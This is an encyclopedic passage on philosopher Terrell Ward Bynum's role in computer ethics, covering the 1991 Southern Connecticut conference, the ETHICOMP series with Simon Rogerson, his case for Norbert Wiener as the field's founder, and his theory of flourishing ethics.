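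The National Conference on Computing and Values met at Southern from 12 to 16 August 1991, with six tracks: privacy; security and crime; software ownership; access to computing; teaching; and campus computing policy. *Conf: Computing and Values* (Bynum 1991), the first call for participation, promised everyone a place in a small working group that would discuss a topic for two mornings and report back on the third. Bynum also offered day care and a barbecue. He hoped for about 85 people from each of six groups: computer professionals, philosophers, social scientists, policy makers, business leaders and academic computing administrators.

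Biographical accounts say that 400 people attended, from 32 states and seven other countries. The first call had set a limit of 500, but in May 1991 *2nd Call, Computing & Values Conference* (Maner 1991) gave the limit as about 400, with places still available. The attendance figure may therefore be the planned capacity rather than an exact count.

The centre's staff spent the next three years editing the results into six printed monographs, six videotapes and a set of course syllabi, which they sent to more than 300 universities. One monograph, *Teaching Computer Ethics*, edited by Bynum, Maner and Fodor, reprints Moor's essay as its first background reading, and later Bynum's address on computer ethics in the computer science curriculum with four commentaries on it. The monograph was probably the conference's most useful product, because a lecturer with no training in ethics could build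 a course from it. The National Science Foundation continued to support such work, granting the university's foundation $74,574 in 1995 for teaching modules on computing and human values.

The organisers of the 1991 meeting called it a national conference, though Southern Connecticut State University's *Computer Ethics Expert Earns Prestigious 'CSU Professor' Title* calls it "the first international computer ethics conference". It was international in a loose sense, since it was planned in cooperation with the Canadian Philosophical Association and other bodies, and people came from abroad.

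It is harder to say whether the conference was the first. A national business ethics conference on computers had already taken place by 1982, when its proceedings appeared as *Ethics and the Management of Computer Technology*. Moor had hosted an international conference on computers and philosophy at Dartmouth in 1988, though its subject was wider than ethics. The closest rival was a conference series that also began in 1991, at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga. According to *Ethics in the computer age*, the proceedings of the series' third meeting, only invited speakers took part in the first two, and the third, in 1994, was "the first truly international one". None of this disproves the university's claim, but it would be safer to call the conference an early and unusually large national one with some foreign participants.

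Southern later had another centre as well, on values in emerging science and technology. Its website carries many of the documents from Bynum's conferences.

### Rogerson and ETHICOMP

Bynum's other main partner, Simon Rogerson, came from industry. He had spent eleven years at the British company Thorn, starting as a programmer and ending as a computer services manager, before he became a lecturer in Leicester in 1983. Rogerson's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) dates his research on ethics to 1994. A year later he was director of a new Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility at De Montfort University in Leicester, which he launched at a conference called ETHICOMP95.

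The conference ran from 28 to 30 March 1995. The programme, which Southern Connecticut State University has online, lists Bynum and Rogerson as conference directors and includes their joint paper on ethical decision making. Maner gave a keynote on unique ethical problems, the subject of his 1996 paper. Times Higher Education (1995) reported that delegates from 14 countries had agreed in principle to set up a global network of centres to promote debate and provide information on socially responsible computing. Rogerson and Bynum were working on the plan together. Five years later Bynum pointed to new research centres in England, Poland, the Netherlands and Italy, but he did not say they formed a network.

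Rogerson took a practical approach from the start, telling the newspaper that companies should carry out "some sort of ethical audit" of their information systems. The audit would focus on likely trouble spots, such as negotiations between users and managers over what a new system would cost and do. In June 1995 he and Bynum made the case to a wider audience in *Cyberspace*, an article in the same newspaper. They wanted developers to consider ethical questions alongside technical and economic ones, and people to examine each new technology before using it, as the pharmaceutical industry examines new drugs. They also called on governments to plan for unemployment and for people too poor to get online.

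Sources disagree about who started ETHICOMP. Rogerson's biography on Abbey's page for his book *Ethical Digital Technology in Practice* says that he "conceived and co-directed" the series, and TechTarget's *Simon Rogerson* says that he founded it, without mentioning Bynum. ETHICOMP's *The Conference*, however, names both men as "founders and joint directors", and Stahl and Ess (2015) also credit both in *20 years of ETHICOMP*. The first idea may well have been Rogerson's, since the 1995 meeting was at his university and launched his centre. But the programme for that meeting, the earliest evidence, presents the two men as equals, and even Rogerson's biography says "co-directed", which implies a partner. The biography says he stepped down in 2013, while his CV says 2015.

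Stahl and Ess think ETHICOMP is most distinctive for bringing together academics and people who build and run computer systems for a living. A sister series, Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry, drew more on philosophers and computer scientists in universities. Stahl and Ess had both chaired ETHICOMP conferences, so they were not neutral, but they conceded that its success in changing practice was "open to debate". Rogerson was more critical in the same journal issue. He found that people were still discussing many of the questions from the first conference, and took this as a sign of too little progress.

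The series did grow. *A short history of ETHICOMPs*, by Garcia Alvarez, Barroso Asenjo and Dookhony, counts more than 800 documents in the proceedings of the first eight conferences, with the number of papers levelling off at about 130 per conference. ETHICOMP reports only about 800 papers after eleven conferences. Its figure may leave out some kinds of contribution, but if both counts cover the same things, the study's is more credible because it is based on the proceedings. The series has also continued since its founders stopped running it. The twenty-second conference met in Lisbon in September 2025, and its proceedings, *Ethical and Social Impacts of Information and Communication Technology*, edited by Alvarez, Arias-Oliva and colleagues, contain 51 full papers chosen from 165 submissions.

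## Historian and theorist of computer ethics, 1999 to the present

While the ETHICOMP conferences were moving around Europe, Bynum began to write the history of computer ethics. In July 1999 he gave a keynote address, "The Foundation of Computer Ethics", at a Melbourne conference that he and Rogerson had helped two Australian scholars set up. He traced the field to Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had written about the ethics of computers in the 1940s and 1950s, long before Maner named the field.

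Computer professionals had known Wiener since the early 1950s as a writer on computers and society, but Bynum noted in *Flourishing Ethics* (2006) that scholars of computer ethics had not examined Wiener's ideas at length before 1999. In *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy*, the philosophers van den Hoven and Weckert credit Bynum with drawing the field's attention to Wiener's importance.

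### The case for Wiener

During the Second World War Wiener helped design an anti-aircraft gun that had to track a fast aeroplane, predict its path and fire at the right moment. The problem led him and his colleagues to cybernetics, the science of control and communication through information feedback in animals and machines. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he explained that a fast computer could act as the central nervous system of an automatic machine, with thermometers or photoelectric cells as its sense organs and motors to do the work. He thought this would be "of unheard-of importance for good and for evil".

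Bynum relies even more on *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), especially its revised edition of 1954. In his 2000 history, he wrote that the book contains an account of the purpose of a human life, four principles of justice, a method for applied ethics, a discussion of the fundamental questions of computer ethics, and examples of its main topics.

The account of life's purpose starts by comparing people with ants. An ant's rigid body limits what it can learn, whereas a person may spend almost half a lifetime learning. On Bynum's reading, Wiener concluded that people flourish by using their flexibility, which they can do in many ways, from nursing to music. Wiener thought that someone made to repeat one task for ever "will not even be a good ant", and that a society that requires this wastes human flexibility.

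Wiener stated the principles of justice without naming them. The names are Bynum's:

- **Freedom:** everyone should be free to develop their human possibilities in full.
- **Equality:** what is just for A and B remains just if they change places.
- **Benevolence:** goodwill between people should have no limits except those of humanity itself.
- **Minimum infringement of freedom:** the community and the state should use compulsion only in ways that do not restrict freedom unnecessarily.

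Bynum admits that Wiener never illustrated these principles or explained how to apply them.

The method is the weakest part of the evidence, because Wiener did not describe one. Bynum inferred it from how Wiener handled particular cases. A person first identifies an ethical question about a new technology and clarifies any ambiguous terms, then tries to settle the question with existing laws and customs. If these are not enough, the person revises them or writes new ones, guided by the purpose of life and the principles of justice. This closely resembles Moor's 1985 essay, and Bynum acknowledges borrowing Moor's description. His term for the existing rules, "received policy cluster", comes from a paper he wrote with Petra Schubert in 1997, so some of the resemblance between Wiener and the later field is Bynum's own work.

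The topics Wiener covered are much better evidence. He wrote about unemployment caused by automatic factories, the responsibilities of computer professionals, and artificial limbs that might give able-bodied people new powers. Bynum also reports Wiener's warning about artificial intelligence, that a machine able to learn would not be obliged to decide as people would, and that anyone who handed it a moral choice would still be responsible for the result. Some of the topics on Bynum's list come from a later book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), but Wiener had clearly seen many of the problems of computer ethics before the field existed.

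### Founder or forerunner?

Bynum has varied in how strongly he credits Wiener with founding computer ethics. In 2000 he wrote that Wiener founded it "as a field of study" during the war. In his 2001 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Computer Ethics*, he wrote only that the field "has its roots" in Wiener's work, and added that no discipline with that name existed from the 1940s through the 1960s. In the entry's 2015 revision, titled *Computer and Information Ethics*, he again called Wiener the founder and wrote that the field has existed since the late 1940s.

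People can work on a subject before it has a name, so the missing name is not a serious problem. It matters more that nobody treated Wiener's books as the start of a new branch of ethics. Bynum himself describes the subject as "nearly undeveloped and unexplored" until the mid-1960s, and the people who then revived it had their own reasons. Donn Parker, of the research institute SRI International, was collecting cases of computer crime. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was appalled when people confided in ELIZA, his program that crudely imitated a psychotherapist. Maner did not know Wiener's work on ethics when he named the field, and Moor developed his theory independently of it. Bynum was the one who later connected them to Wiener.

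In her foreword to *The Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics*, edited by Himma and Tavani (2008), Deborah Johnson wrote that computer ethics began to emerge as a scholarly field later, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. She called Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) the first extended work to draw attention to the deep social implications of computers. Wiener's 1950 book is a counterexample to her second claim, but not to her first. Bynum's chapter in the *Handbook* begins with Wiener, so the volume contains two different starting points for the field.

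A more recent history, Müller's *The History of Digital Ethics* (2022), supports Johnson's dates. Müller says Wiener warned early about control through machines, but dates the emergence of the discipline to after 1980, as computers moved into offices and homes. Müller also thinks that Johnson, not Maner, was probably the first to use the term "computer ethics", in an article about engineering students. Maner could still have used it earlier in his teaching, as Bynum says he did.

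Capurro (2013), in *Information Ethics*, starts much earlier, with Greek arguments about freedom of speech and Plato's doubts about writing. This is awkward for Bynum's 2015 entry, in which he broadened his claim and credited Wiener with founding "information ethics", a field wide enough to cover journalism, libraries and books. People had argued about the ethics of these for centuries, and Müller cites a Prussian postal order of 1712 that protected the privacy of letters. Bynum's claim is easier to defend if it is only about computers.

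Bynum's best reply to the charge of neglect is that Wiener was so far ahead of his time that others did not follow him. That answers the charge if founding a field means being the first to set out its main ideas. But in the same entry, Bynum writes that the birth of an academic field also requires a critical mass of scholars, with courses, conferences and journals, and he calls 1985 the pivotal year. By that standard, Wiener was the field's first major thinker but not its founder, and "roots" was the better word.

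### Two predictions

Bynum also asked in his histories whether computer ethics had a future. Two philosophers had suggested at ETHICOMP conferences that it might disappear as a separate subject, though he thought their reasons were very different.

In 1995, Krystyna Górniak-Kocikowska predicted that computer ethics would grow into a global ethic and replace theories that had developed in particular regions. She argued that the ethical theories of Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions by their effects on happiness, and Immanuel Kant, who based morality on duty, were responses to the upheaval that followed the printing press. She expected the computer revolution to produce a new theory in the same way. She thought this theory would be global because computer networks cross borders, so rules for using them would work only if most users everywhere respected them.

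Her conclusion goes further than her argument. Rules for a worldwide network may have to be shared to be effective, but it does not follow that people will come to share them. They may keep using rules that work badly. Bynum notes that she did not try to say what the principles of the global ethic would be.

In Rome in 1999, Johnson predicted that computers would become so ordinary that people would stop treating the moral questions around them as a special kind. Müller gives the example of how to behave in a romantic relationship. Much of the relationship may take place through computers, but on Johnson's view the ethical question is still about the relationship. In her words, "computer ethics has become ordinary ethics", and ordinary ethics has become computer ethics.

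In 2000 Bynum called Johnson's hypothesis "essentially the opposite" of Górniak-Kocikowska's. He took Johnson to mean that the theories of Bentham and Kant would survive as the foundation of ethics, while Górniak-Kocikowska expected something new to replace them. He put Wiener and Maner on Górniak-Kocikowska's side. But in the 2001 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he called the two predictions "not inconsistent", because he now took Johnson's to be about whether people would keep using the name "computer ethics".

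Both readings are reasonable because they answer different questions. The two philosophers agreed that computer ethics would stop being a separate field, but disagreed about whether the ordinary ethics that absorbed it would have new foundations. The second question is more important, and their disagreement over it continues the older dispute between Maner and Johnson about whether computers create new moral problems.

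Moor expected something in between, an ethical theory that work in computer ethics would leave "recognizable but reconfigured". In Müller's view, Moor seems to have been right. Müller also finds the name "computer ethics" dated, but his preferred term, "digital ethics", still names a separate subject, so to that extent Johnson's prediction has not yet come true.

By 2015 Bynum thought that Górniak-Kocikowska "may well be right". As evidence he cited two recent theories, his own and one by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. These theories show that philosophers were trying to write a global ethic, but not that people around the world were adopting one.

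### Flourishing ethics

Bynum presented an early version of his theory, "A Copernican Revolution in Ethics?", in Sweden in June 2005 and published it the next year as "Flourishing Ethics". The article opens with an idea from Thomas Kuhn, who taught Bynum at Princeton, that scientists look for a new theory when the old one leaves too many results unexplained. Bynum thought ethics had three such anomalies: followers of one theory often reject all the others, every major theory handles some cases badly, and theories made for human beings do not fit robots or cyborgs (people merged with machines).

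He divided the theory into two parts. The first, which he called human-centred, combines ideas from Aristotle, Wiener and Moor. From Aristotle he took the idea that people flourish by doing excellently what human beings are especially equipped to do, which is to reason. He also drew on his 1986 thesis, which argued that thinking, for Aristotle, requires images left behind by perception, and that these images are part of the body. He could therefore describe Aristotle's animals and people as processors of information, much as Wiener described them. He also compared Aristotle's practical syllogism to an "if ... then" instruction in a computer.

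Despite the likeness between their ideas, Bynum found no sign that Wiener had based his on Aristotle's, and he found some evidence that Wiener thought Aristotle's biology was mostly classification. Bynum also conceded that a few passages in Aristotle appear to contradict his own interpretation.

Moor contributed a theory he called "just consequentialism". A policy must first pass a test of impartiality, so that nobody gets a private set of rules. People then compare the effects of the passing policies on life, happiness and autonomy, though they need not choose the best one. Bynum thought all three thinkers held that people need both autonomy and a just society to flourish. He did not want to replace other theories. For example, a follower of Kant could accept the emphasis on autonomy, and a follower of Bentham could accept the concern for happiness.

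Bynum raised an objection to this first part himself. A theory concerned only with human flourishing ignores the suffering of animals, and harsher critics would call it "speciesism", an arrogant preference for one's own species. He accepted the point and answered it with the second part, general flourishing ethics, which covers everything in the universe. The argument has four steps:

1. All physical things are patterns of information carried by matter and energy.
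2. Entropy, which physicists first described as a measure of heat that can no longer do useful work, also measures lost information. As it increases, it eventually destroys every pattern, including everything that anyone values. It is therefore the greatest natural evil.
3. Living things, ecosystems, societies and some machines create order around them, and so reduce entropy locally, even though they increase it in the universe as a whole.
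4. It is therefore good when they flourish, and ethics should aim at their flourishing as well as that of human beings.

Wiener supplied the second step when he called entropy "the devil" and an "arch enemy" of order, but he did not draw Bynum's conclusion. His own ethics dealt only with people.

The step from physics to ethics is hard to accept. Even if entropy destroys everything people value, it does not follow that whatever resists entropy is good. A thriving colony of plague bacteria creates local order, and so does an efficient dictatorship. Bynum avoids such cases by adding a moral condition each time. He wants just societies and "well-behaved" machines to flourish. But justice and good behaviour are not quantities of entropy, so these conditions must come from elsewhere, presumably the human-centred part of the theory. He could correctly reply that nothing valuable can exist without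 order, but this would make order useful rather than good in itself.

Bynum credited Floridi with the first complete version of general flourishing ethics. In Floridi's theory, everything that exists, even a stone, is an "informational object" that deserves at least a little respect, although other considerations can override it. Bynum used the physicists' concept of entropy, but Floridi wrote that he "most emphatically" did not mean that concept when he used the word. The two theories may recommend similar attitudes to nature, but their foundations differ.

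In 2006 Bynum was writing a book on flourishing ethics. It had apparently not appeared by the time of Kantar and Bynum's *Global ethics for the digital age* (2021), which they described as apparently the first extended analysis of the subject. The article discusses four thinkers, adding Rogerson to Aristotle, Wiener and Moor. Its abstract describes flourishing ethics as "not a single ethical theory" but a family of similar ones, which people in many cultures could apply. This more modest claim suits the material better, because Bynum had never shown that Aristotle, Wiener and Moor held one theory, though they have a good deal in common.

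### Information and the nature of the universe

The general theory depends on a view of reality that Bynum developed from Wiener's remark that information is neither matter nor energy. Wiener thought a person is a pattern, not a fixed collection of material. The body replaces nearly all its atoms every few years, but the person survives because the pattern does. Wiener compared people to whirlpools in a river.

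Bynum believed that physics had since confirmed this picture. He cited the Princeton physicist John Wheeler, who proposed that every physical thing ultimately consists of answers to yes-or-no questions, and Jacob Bekenstein, who worked out a limit on how much information a region of space can hold. Their work does not confirm the picture, because Wheeler's proposal is still speculative and a limit on the information in a region does not show that the region is made of information.

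The kind of information Bynum meant also raises a difficulty. It is the kind that Claude Shannon, a founder of information theory, learned to measure, and telephone wires and DNA carry it whether or not it means anything to anyone. By Shannon's measure, a string of random letters contains more information than a poem of the same length, because the next letter is harder to predict. Bynum reduced the problem by speaking of "available" information, but people flourish through meaning, and he admitted that nobody yet knows how physical information gives rise to meaning.

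Bynum later placed this work in a longer tradition. In *The Nature of the Universe, Human Nature and Contemporary Information Ethics*, he argues that ideas about human nature have usually been the foundation of ethics in both East and West. His examples include Confucian and Taoist thought in China and Aristotle's biology in Greece. If he is right about this history, a new scientific picture of human beings could well change ethics. It would still have to explain why some patterns of information matter more than others, since a hospital and a bomb are both patterns of information.

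### Edited books

Bynum also edited three books with his long-standing collaborators Moor and Rogerson. Moor co-edited *The Digital Phoenix* (1998), on how computers were changing philosophy, and *Cyberphilosophy* (2002), on the intersection of philosophy and computing. Rogerson co-edited *Computer Ethics and Professional Responsibility* (2004), which Himma and Tavani group with anthologies on professional ethics. The subjects match the co-editors' backgrounds, Moor's in philosophy and Rogerson's in industry.

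### Honours and present position

The American Philosophical Association gave Bynum its Barwise Prize for his lifelong work on computing and human values. Southern Connecticut State University's *Bynum Honored as New CSU Professor* dates the prize to 2009, while other biographical accounts give 2008. In 2009 he also received the first Weizenbaum Award from the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology. The field was still small, and Moor had been the society's president in 2008. The International Association for Computing and Philosophy gave Bynum its Covey Award in 2011.

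In December 2016 Bynum became a Connecticut State University Professor, the highest academic honour in the state university system. Each of the system's four universities can have at most three such professors at a time, and he was the first from Southern's philosophy department. At the ceremony, the university's president said that Bynum had been a delegate to two United Nations summits.

Southern has repeatedly called Bynum the "founding father" of computer ethics. Troy Paddock, who chaired the selection committee, attributed the phrase to "more than one scholar", and the president attributed it to "many scholars" in his speech (Southern Connecticut State University, *CSU Professor Ceremony*, 2016). Neither man named any. Bynum himself calls Wiener the founder. Himma and Tavani call Bynum one of the "pioneers" who helped to establish the field as an independent area of applied ethics in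 the 1980s, a description that is easier to support.

His 2021 article with Kantar, the latest dated record of his position, lists him in Southern's Department of Philosophy. He turned eighty that year, and it is unclear whether he has since retired.
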